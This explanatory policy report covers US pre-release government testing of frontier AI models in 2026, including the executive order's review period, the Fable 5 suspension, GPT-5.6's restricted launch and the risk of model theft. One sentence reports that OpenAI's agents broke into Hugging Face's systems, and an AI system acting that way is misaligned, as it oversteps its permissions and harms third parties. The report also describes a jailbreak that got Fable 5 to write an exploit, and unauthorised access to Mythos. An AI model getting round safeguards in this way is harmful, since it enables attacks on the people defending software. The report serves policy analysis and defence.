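CAISI was testing unreleased models before the order. It had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic dating from 2024, and in early May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements to fit Trump's AI policy. By then CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.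 The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that companies also gave CAISI versions with weaker safeguards.

Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, explains why this did not settle who should test models like Mythos. CAISI's experts may lack the security agencies' hacking skills or access to classified information. The Commerce Department wanted to keep its leading role, but the intelligence agencies wanted it for themselves. Under the signed order, the NSA decides what is covered, and Commerce is one of the departments the others must consult.

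The length of the review changed more than anything else during drafting. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 20 May described a plan for companies to share models at least 90 days before public release. The draft printed in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* instead has "up to 90 days" before release to trusted partners, so 90 days was the maximum. Some companies wanted 14 days, according to CNN reporting cited in ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*.

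Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May but called off the signing while executives were travelling to the ceremony. Kahn reports that David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, had called Trump to object, as had Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies build advanced models. Musk has denied pressing for the delay, according to PYMNTS. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported the order. Politico instead attributed the delay to the top chief executives being unable to come, an explanation Gizmodo repeats.

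Trump signed a revised version 12 days later. It is nearly identical to the draft, which already ruled out licensing. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), identifies two notable changes: the signed version cuts the maximum review period from 90 days to 30 and adds the Secretary of Commerce to the list of officials to consult.

No published estimate of how long the tests take supports 14, 30 or 90 days. The nearest thing to a reason is a post Sacks wrote on the day of the signing, quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). He called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could take part "without delaying new model releases". That reason concerns companies' schedules, not whether 30 days is long enough to find a danger.

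The table compares the three numbers. The revenue column applies the formula from the Mythos case to Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, with the same low and high assumptions. The last column uses Sacks's estimate that the US is six to nine months ahead of China. Both columns assume the launch waits for the whole review.

| Length of review | Working days | Revenue Anthropic would defer | Share of the lead over China |
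|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (some companies' request) | 10 | $0.2 to $1.0 billion | 5 to 8% |
| 30 days (signed order) | 20 to 22 | $0.4 to $2.2 billion | 11 to 16% |
| 90 days (May draft) | 64 or 65 | $1.3 to $6.7 billion | 33 to 49% |

Fourteen days would be enough for METR's usual agent tests, which take one to two weeks, if nothing went wrong. Thirty days is about as long as the 20 working days in the European code of practice, though this may be a coincidence. Ninety days might be enough for a trial with human participants, but such trials mostly test biology, and the order covers only hacking.

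The table leaves out the delay's effect on customers. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that companies building on frontier models may also have to wait for new capabilities.

The 30-day review may cause no delay, as Sacks claims, if the government tests an early checkpoint while the company finishes the model. But if a company needs two weeks to prepare a launch once the model is finished, a full 30-day review of the finished version would delay the launch by 16 days.

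Sacks also wrote that the people involved had agreed to apply the order only to a big jump in hacking ability, such as Mythos, and not to a small upgrade, such as Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. This would exempt most releases. The order contains no such rule, so the exemption depends on where the NSA sets its classified threshold.

### Would reviews cost the US its lead over China?

Trump told reporters that he had postponed the May order because he did not want to get in the way of America's lead in AI. He thought it "could have been a blocker", according to Mitchell (2026), in *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*. About a week after the signing, Sacks argued that the US was so little ahead of China that "every month counts", as Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* reports. He was arguing against something stricter than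 the order, an agency that would approve AI models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

By Sacks's numbers, a month is a substantial part of the lead. But if reviews delay every release by a month, a company stays one month behind its original schedule rather than falling another month behind each time. For example, launches planned for January, May and September would move to February, June and October. The delays add up only if each one also postpones work on the next model.

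Semafor argues that the real purpose of the rules is to give the US government a head start on upcoming models, which could help it with both cyber attack and cyber defence. If the race with China is about military and intelligence power, a month in which only the developer and the NSA have a model may strengthen the American position. The argument that the delay shrinks the US lead is stronger for commercial competition, in which a Chinese company can sell its model while an American one waits.

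The order doesn't slow Chinese developers. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy on two Chinese open models: "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen."

Sacks's other objection has held up better. According to Kahn, he told Trump that voluntary vetting would become licensing in practice and that a later administration could make it compulsory. The White House had already stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies that spring. On 25 June, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reported that officials had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners.

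Neither of these interventions depended on the 30-day framework, which officials had not finished. This suggests that the government will intervene in launches whether or not it has a written procedure. A procedure with a time limit might make delays shorter and more predictable, but the June order is too weak to guarantee this.

Many of Trump's supporters wanted him to go further. His former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 others asked him to require testing and approval of powerful models. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, 79% of Republican voters favoured government testing before release and 87% wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models. These figures show that these voters would accept some delay, but they aren't evidence against Sacks's claim about China.

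OpenAI answered the objection in the same week as the order with *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which proposed mandatory tests that could not delay a launch indefinitely. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis of the plan by the Institute for Security and Technology, explains that CAISI would have to evaluate frontier models before release but could not block them, and that a company could launch its model if CAISI missed the deadline. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a stricter system, modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

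Under OpenAI's plan, the longest possible delay is known in advance, which would please investors and anyone worried about China. But an understaffed CAISI would miss its deadlines, and untested models would go on sale. There are also no agreed methods yet for measuring several of the dangers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. That same June, the White House issued a directive restricting CAISI, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

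OpenAI has its own reasons to want a federal law. Its plan would replace a growing number of state laws with a single set of rules, and mandatory tests would bind rivals that might skip voluntary ones. But by September it accepted that safety might take time. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments", as The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports. In a policy statement that month, OpenAI called for compatible international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop. The US could slow down without losing its lead if China joined such an agreement, but none exists.

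### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The White House then decided not to publish it. On 4 August it showed the document to selected companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The companies could not scan or photograph it, so they have to work partly from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026).

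Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on that meeting. They told reporters that the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have "state-of-the-art" abilities and pose national security risks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August adds that the framework doesn't clearly define either condition. One person told Axios that the definition amounts to the government telling companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model. This is much vaguer than the measured threshold in the order, though the NSA's classified benchmark may supply the missing detail.

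Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This makes Sacks's promise of no delay harder to keep, because the review can overlap only with late work such as building safeguards and preparing servers.

During the 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) takes "employees" to mean the company's own staff.

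If so, the review could slow research as well as sales, though probably not by much unless the new model was as big an advance as Mythos. The rule would also have a safety benefit, because a model used inside a company can do harm before its release. OpenAI's agents were using an unreleased model when they broke into Hugging Face's systems that summer.

The White House has said little about why it keeps the framework private. An official argued only that unclassified information need not be something "we are going to broadcast to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Semafor's point about a head start is a better argument, since a rival government could learn from the tests which abilities US agencies look for and which they already have. But the order had already classified the benchmark, and a rival would probably gain little from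 knowing how a company submits a model, which office receives it or when the review period starts.

Secrecy about those matters prevents companies that haven't seen the rules from planning for them, and small companies are the least likely to have seen them. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that more than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Developers of open models are outside the review and avoid the wait, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved.

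Other critics object to secret rules on principle. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" (Forlini 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation, saw a licensing system forming in secret. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill on frontier AI, wanted a civilian agency in charge so that the public could question it. They disagree about how much the government should regulate, but none can check how strict the present system is. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

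Little is known about how officials have used the framework. Forlini lists four models that the government was involved with before the framework was ready: Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, a month after the White House meeting. Six days later, Axios reported that companies still did not know how to engage the government or who would review their models. If Astra went through the new process, important parts of it were probably improvised.

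Astra's dates show how a review could fit into a launch. If OpenAI had given agencies access on 7 August, when it announced that it could not rule out critical hacking ability, a full 30 days would have ended on 6 September, three days after the actual launch. The review would have added very little delay, because OpenAI spent those weeks testing the model and building safeguards anyway. However, the agencies would have had to review a model that was still changing.

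### When reviews have to queue

A model may now have to pass through several government offices. The NSA decides whether it is covered, a group of officials from different agencies reviews it, and CAISI may test it under its own agreement with the company. The total time depends on whether these offices work at the same time or one after another.

Foreign testers complicate this further. According to a September 2026 press report, the US government asked AI companies to let US agencies test new models before UK AISI does. The two countries had worked together more closely the year before. NIST (2025), CAISI's parent agency, describes how CAISI and UK AISI tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in partnership.

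The June order may already give the US government first access to models. Its 30-day review comes before a company gives the model to "other trusted partners", so UK AISI would have to wait if it counts as one. In August it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

Going first could mean that US agencies start a day before UK AISI, which would hardly matter, or that UK AISI waits until they finish. Suppose a company has a near-final model 35 days before its planned launch, and US agencies use their full 30 days. If UK AISI waits, it has five days left. To give it four weeks as well, the company needs 58 days and must postpone the launch by 23. If both governments start on the first day, each can have four weeks without delaying the launch.

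Companies under commercial pressure will probably keep the launch date and give the second tester less time. UK AISI had only three working days for its misalignment tests of Opus 4.6, and it did not have time to finish its agent tests of Astra. A strict US-first rule would make rushed or unfinished tests more common, and it might lead to skipped tests rather than a later release. The British tests only partly overlap with the American ones, since the June order concerns hacking and UK AISI also looks for sabotage and attempts to evade monitoring.

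Companies can also have to wait for the same reviewers. If three companies submit models on the same Monday and a single team needs ten working days to test each one, the team reaches the third model four weeks later, with two working days left in that model's 30-day period. The third company can then launch a model that the government has barely tested, or wait another week and a half. The order allows it to launch, but a company that wants government contracts or fears export controls may choose to wait. Adding staff would shorten the queue, and so would reviewing only models with big jumps in ability, as Sacks described.

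New commitments in the autumn added outside auditors to the system. On 29 September, AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises. The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. On 3 December the White House announced deadlines for carrying out the accord, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

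These deadlines do not set how long any model must be tested. Auditors can examine how a company monitors its AI agents or protects its weights at any time of year, so their work need not delay a launch. It would cause a delay if a company or the government required an auditor to approve each new model before release. The auditor would then need access to the finished model in the same few weeks as everyone else testing it.

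## Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6: two launches interrupted in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order on reviews, the Commerce Department put export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations at the White House's request.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
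|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected cyber-defence partners |
| Friday 12 June | The export-control order reaches Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time, and it disables both models |
| Friday 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to its first partners |
| Tuesday 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the export controls |
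| Wednesday 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| Thursday 9 July | OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to everyone |

### Fable 5: three days on sale, 18 days off

Fable 5 was tested before release. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of people working on its cyber safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams. Anthropic's staff and outside testers, including the US government and UK AISI, tried to break those safeguards. Together they spent thousands of hours on it, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that would unlock a wide range of dangerous help.

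Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower one. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon reportedly shared its findings with the Trump administration. According to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, this made the White House worry that China could gain access to the model's abilities.

The order barred all foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the two models. Americans could legally have kept using them, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. Its older models stayed on sale.

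Mythos 5 came back first, for a set of US organisations, although it had weaker safeguards than Fable 5. Officials could vet a short list of organisations but not the general public. Press accounts put Fable 5's absence at two weeks (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*) or three (*Fable's Return and Fallout*). It was unavailable for 18 full days, from 13 to 30 June, and for parts of 12 June and 1 July.

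During those days, Anthropic reviewed Amazon's report with the government and trained a new classifier, an automated filter that detects hacking requests. It blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both extremely strong. The new filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, so customers still faced some disruption after the suspension ended.

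### Was the jailbreak dangerous?

The letter to Anthropic did not explain the security concern in detail. The next day, David Sacks said publicly that Anthropic had "refused to fix" a jailbreak and that the issue was "easily resolved". Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding.

Anthropic mainly argued that the jailbreak unlocked nothing special. To leave room for error, it sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin wider than ever for Fable 5. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique got requests within that margin past the filters but did not unlock the dangerous abilities they guard. Anthropic checked this by testing other models on the same flaws. Several weaker models could find them, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, and all eight models tested could write the one exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

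If these tests are right, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners could not deny China this ability. But the tests don't address every possible reason for the order. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) notes that Semafor had cited a suspicion of distillation (training one model on another's answers). A Chinese company could want Fable 5's answers for that purpose even if the model had no hacking ability.

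Anthropic also warned that the same standard, applied to the whole industry, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". This is true if one narrow jailbreak is enough to recall a model, because every safeguard now in use has such weaknesses. But officials left GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on sale, although both could do what Amazon had got Fable 5 to do. They may have worried more about what a better jailbreak could get from Fable 5 than about what this one produced. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that Anthropic itself had judged Mythos 5, the version without Fable 5's safeguards, too great a cyber risk for public release. A standard that applied only to models of that class would have affected very few launches in June 2026.

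Finding a flaw in order to fix it is much the same work as finding it in order to attack, and neither side could remove that difficulty. During the suspension, *AI #173*, a commentary on the week's news, argued that Anthropic could stop people from getting around the filters in this way only by taking away much of Fable's ability to code. Anthropic blocked the one technique without going that far, but the extra false alarms suggest that the objection was partly right.

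### GPT-5.6 and the government's list of customers

OpenAI's launch went differently because two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to restrict GPT-5.6 before its release. Axios described this as the first time the government had made such a request of an American AI company. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the administration would approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). The administration reportedly wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model.

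The concern was reasonable, because GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive on the hacking test ExploitBench with Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had held back. OpenAI replied that Sol could find bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not produced a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed the model below its "critical" threshold for cyber risk.

OpenAI accepted the request but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. It objected to officials deciding who gets a model, not to long testing. It had proposed mandatory government tests earlier that month, and it had already used more than 700,000 GPU hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) on automated attacks against GPT-5.6's safeguards. On 1,000 chips, that would take about 29 days.

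*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that about 20 organisations got access on 26 June. General access followed 13 days later, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here, with a trio of options* (2026). If OpenAI would otherwise have launched the model for everyone on 26 June, the request delayed general access by 13 days. Some of that time was useful, because OpenAI continued its testing and wanted to learn from the partners whether the safeguards interfered with legitimate work.

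The two interventions partly offset each other's effects on competition between the companies. While Fable 5 was suspended, OpenAI could not sell GPT-5.6 to the public, and its best public model was GPT-5.5. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, eight days before GPT-5.6 became generally available.

### The search for Anthropic's losses

Anthropic's IPO filing mentions the suspension as a risk. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company warned of similar actions in future and of "significant reputational harm", but gives no figure for lost sales. The filing also mentions possible "material revenue losses", but this refers to February, when Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A warning that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts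 also concerns the Pentagon dispute, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

The suspension caused no obvious drop in Anthropic's sales. Its run rate grew 38%, from $47 billion in May, before the suspension, to $65 billion in July, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic's Priciest AI Model Struggles for Adoption as Cheaper Rivals Gain Ground*, which summarises reporting by the *Financial Times*. The most optimistic investors had hoped for more than $80 billion, so the figures don't rule out lost revenue.

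The best clue to the size of the loss is how much customers spent on Fable 5 once they could buy it again. Among the 70,000 businesses whose spending is tracked by the payments company Ramp, Fable 5 accounted for only about 11% of spending on Anthropic's tools more than two months after the launch, and the share had stopped growing. Anthropic's revenue averaged $127 million a day in the second quarter, so 11% of 18 days' revenue is about $250 million, or roughly 2% of the quarter's total. The true loss was probably smaller, because many customers who couldn't use Fable 5 would have paid for Opus instead.

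This estimate could also be too low. Demand is often highest just after a launch, and some companies may have avoided Fable 5 later because they feared another suspension. But analysts and investors mainly blamed the price. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Opus and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By August, the risk of new restrictions had become a secondary concern for business customers.

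All 18 days of the suspension fell in the second quarter, when Anthropic grew fast. The suspension could have contributed to the company's slower growth in the third quarter only through lasting effects, such as customers who had moved elsewhere or put off signing.

Other explanations are at least as good. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* mentions unpopular Opus models, stronger competition, claims that customers use AI less in the summer, and data retention. Anthropic keeps the data of Fable 5's customers for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and it admitted in June that this policy had "real costs for us with customers". The policy is a safety measure, but Anthropic had adopted it before the government stepped in. The company also made an operating loss in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic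 revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026).

### Rivals and investors during the suspension

That June, the Chinese company Zhipu gave developers an attractive new alternative when it released GLM-5.2, an open model built for long programming jobs. According to *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model*, it came second only to Claude Opus 4.8 on three tests made up of tasks lasting several hours. Opus 4.8 was one of the models Anthropic could still sell, so customers who lost Fable 5 could get a stronger coding model than GLM-5.2 without leaving Anthropic.

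Some developers switched to other models anyway. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to models from many companies, weekly traffic grew from about 24 trillion tokens at the start of June to 32 trillion in the second half of the month. Anthropic's share of that traffic shrank while the share of Zhipu's GLM models grew. GLM-5.2 came out in the first full week of the suspension, so the effects of the suspension and the new model are hard to separate. Traffic shares are also a poor guide to revenue. Because total traffic grew by a third, Claude's traffic could have grown even though Anthropic's share fell.

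Investors barely reacted. A contract for betting on the price of Anthropic's shares before they are publicly traded fell 3.7%, according to FeedBagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown*. The market was small, with $8.6 million in open bets on a company valued at $965 billion, so a few traders could have moved the price.

After the suspension, FutureSearch, which makes forecasts with AI, hardly changed its central forecasts of Anthropic's revenue and value, but its bad scenarios got worse. It lowered its estimate of the chance of a share sale by late May 2027 from 88% to 78%. Its pessimistic estimate of the company's value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion after the controls ended. These figures are one forecaster's estimates and don't measure any actual loss. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, a month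 earlier than FutureSearch had expected before the suspension, which suggests that the suspension didn't delay the sale.

Much of the rest is commentary. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that foreign customers might turn to suppliers in their own countries and that OpenAI might hesitate over its next launch for fear of losing billions. Both outcomes are plausible, but he also expected the standoff to end within 48 hours.

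### Why a surprise can cost more per day

A suspension takes away a model that customers may already depend on, whereas a scheduled review only delays a new one. Suppose a software company has five engineers who need three days to move its product to a new model and test it, which is 15 engineer-days of work. If a review delays the model by 18 days, they make the move 18 days later, but it takes the same amount of work. If the model is suspended after they have moved, they spend another 15 engineer-days going back to the old one, and would need 15 more to return to the new one. The company may well decide not to return, in which case the model's developer loses sales long after the suspension has ended.

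This mattered less for Fable 5 than it might have, because few large customers could have rebuilt their products around it in the three days before its suspension. A suspension three months after launch would have been far more disruptive, so the modest losses in June are poor evidence of what a later recall would cost.

A company can also break its promises to customers through no fault of its own. Those who buy Claude through another company's platform have a contract with that company, which may know no more than they do. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* reports that the developer platform Vercel told its users it did not "know if or when access to the model will be restored". The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised Anthropic's peers and their customers to consider whether they needed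 controls to check users' nationality. Such controls are expensive for any business with foreign staff, which might have to pay for them even if no further order came.

Idle chips were probably a small problem for Anthropic. The company wrote in its filing that demand for its models consistently "exceeds available compute", so it could use the chips that had been running Fable 5 to serve Opus. When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic let subscribers spend only half of their weekly allowance on it, and only until 7 July, after which they had to pay extra to use it. Anthropic would have had little reason to set these limits if it had plenty of idle chips. A developer with more chips than its customers needed would lose more from a sudden stop, because it would have no time to find another use for them.

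Uncertainty about when the interruption will end does harm that is harder to measure. On 17 June, an Anthropic executive said the controls could be lifted "within a few days", according to Oninvest. The next day, FutureSearch's central estimate for when they would end was 22 July, with a range from late June to the end of January 2027. Customers will probably stay with Opus if they expect to wait a week, but they have good reason to try a rival if they fear waiting until January. The interruption also takes staff away from planned work. Anthropic's people "flocked" to Washington that week to negotiate, according to Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO*.

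OpenAI may have considered all this when it agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, which it described as the best way to reach the general public within weeks. It had just seen the government force a rival's model offline, and could reasonably prefer limiting the model to 20 customers for 13 days to risking a recall. If that was its reasoning, the suspension of Fable 5 also helped to delay GPT-5.6, and OpenAI and its customers bore part of the suspension's cost.

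Both companies asked for clearer rules. Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic says Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure. The company also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and staff to help the testers.

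Such a scale could help officials and companies agree on which discoveries justify a recall, but it would not bind the government. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Yet the order of 2 June had given them no power to require such approval.

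## Whether confidential testing exposes models to theft or spying

Officials reportedly acted against Fable 5 partly because they feared that China could gain access to its abilities. That danger remains while a company tests a model or holds it back, because the weights are stored on its servers, and testers, partners and officials use the model or hear about it.

Nobody has publicly documented a theft of a frontier model's weights through an outside evaluator. But in 2026, intruders gained access to a restricted model, an evaluator's account and an AI company's internal messages.

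### What a thief could take

The weights are the most valuable target. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) explains that a thief who copies them gets a model that took billions of dollars to develop and can run it without the developer's safeguards. The developer can't take the model back or see what the thief does with it. The thief still needs enough computing power to run it, which would stop many criminals but not a large state.

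Outside testers rarely have the weights. Someone who stole a tester's password could use the model through the interface, but only until the company cancelled the account. Someone who stole a tester's laptop might also find the test questions and results. A stolen tester's account can be more dangerous than a customer's because it may give access to a helpful-only version of the model. Charnock and colleagues add that testers who can fine-tune a model or examine its safety filters learn how to get around those filters, and that this knowledge would help an attacker if it leaked.

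Answers can also reveal details of a model's size and design. Some interfaces return log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, and researchers have used them to work out such details. These might interest a competitor, but they reveal far less than the weights would.

Little is known about what government agencies hold. CAISI's agreements allow tests in classified environments, according to The Decoder, but the White House has not published its framework for the 30-day review. If an agency tests a model through the developer's interface, a spy inside the agency could get the model's answers and the test results. These would show a rival government what attacks the model can carry out. A classified network with no connection to the developer's servers would need its own copy of the weights. That network may be harder to break into than an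 AI company, but a second copy still adds to the risk of theft. If the monthly chance of theft were 1% at the company and 0.2% at the agency, the second copy would raise the total chance to about 1.2%.

A rival can also benefit just from knowing about a model. In 2022, rumours of Claude reportedly led OpenAI to launch ChatGPT within two weeks. Testers learn what a new model can do, and some are also told roughly when it will launch. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

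| Where the thief gets in | What the thief gains | What the company can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| The company's servers | The weights | Very little once they are gone |
| A tester's account or device | Answers, test questions and results | Cancel the account |
| A government system | Answers and results, or the weights if the agency has a copy | Cancel access, but not recover a copy |
| Staff, meetings and messages | The model's abilities, methods and launch date | Change its plans |

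### What a longer wait adds

Nobody knows the monthly chance that someone will steal a model's weights. If it were a constant 1%, the chance of theft would be about 1% during a 30-day review and about 3% (1 − 0.99³) during a three-month hold.

Not all of that 3% risk is due to the hold, because the weights remain worth stealing after release. Over a full year, the chance of theft is about 11%, whether the company releases the model immediately or after three months. The hold matters because someone who steals the model during it may have it before defenders do. Once the model is on sale, defenders can use it to find and repair flaws in their own software.

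Anthropic reduced the danger from theft by giving early access to Mythos Preview to defenders such as Microsoft, Apple and Google. These partners got the model six weeks after Anthropic's staff. If the chance of theft was 1% a month, the chance of a theft in those six weeks was about 1.4%. For the rest of the time the model was held back, a thief would have had access that most of the world lacked, but the partners would have had it too.

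Releasing a model is also risky, because anyone with an account can try to misuse it and a rival can train a model on its answers. OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of copying its models in this way, according to Babel's *FT*, a summary of reporting by the *Financial Times*. In the example, a three-month hold carries a 3% chance that a thief gets the model before most defenders do. After an immediate release, criminals can certainly try to use the model, although they face safeguards and the company can close their accounts. For a model as good at hacking as Mythos, with its safeguards unfinished, the 3% chance of theft looks like the smaller danger.

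Delaying a model's release for testing may lower the total risk of theft. The company can use the time to improve its security, and it needs fewer machines to run the model for its staff and a few partners than for millions of customers. The research organisation RAND (2024) advised AI companies to keep all copies of their weights on a limited number of closely monitored systems, which is easier before launch. The table shows the chance of theft within a year of the model being ready, under three invented assumptions.

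| Assumption | Released at once | Held for three months |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is always 1% a month | 11% | 11% |
| Work during the hold halves the risk from then on | 11% | 7% |
| Release doubles the risk to 2% a month | 22% | 19% |

In the second case, the company could improve its security without holding the model back. Holding it back helps only if the engineers would otherwise have been too busy with the launch to do the security work.

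The risk depends on who wants the model. RAND estimated that an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software around a model, while the most capable states would have more than an 80% chance. It proposed five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger kind of attacker. In December 2026, the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the assessments, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or slightly below level three. That should be enough to stop ordinary criminals but not the best state hackers. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* notes that the newspaper's report contains no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models.

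Anthropic had already acknowledged in its August risk report that its security could not stop sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state-backed hackers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). The company said no other leading developer had reached the necessary level of security either. It later delayed training its next model, partly to protect its weights.

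### The leaks and break-ins of 2026

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a small group from a private Discord chat started using the model without permission. The chat is devoted to gathering intelligence on unreleased AI models, according to The Next Web. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of how the group got access. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group then guessed where the model was, using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup.

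The group still had access two weeks later, when Bloomberg published its story, but had reportedly not used Mythos for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through one of its vendors' systems. The group could use the model but did not have its weights. These reports do not link the leak to a safety evaluator.

Mythos's partners probably exposed it to more risk than its testers did. Anthropic had given the model to about 40 companies, and David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people at those companies could use it. If each person had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking a login in any month, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18% a month with 2,000 people and 0.2% with 20 testers. Lindner also concluded that China must already have gained access. He offered no evidence, but a group of enthusiasts had gained access,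 so a state plausibly could too.

Mythos had leaked before the announcement, too. *Fortune* learned of the model from details Anthropic had left in a publicly accessible database, so rivals could start preparing for it without stealing anything.

In March of that year, attackers stole an API key from the evaluator METR. An API key is a code that lets software use a model. The attackers used the key for three weeks and spent about $600,000 in credits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. The key gave access only to public models, which the attackers could have paid to use. In May, attackers probed METR's public servers and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information.

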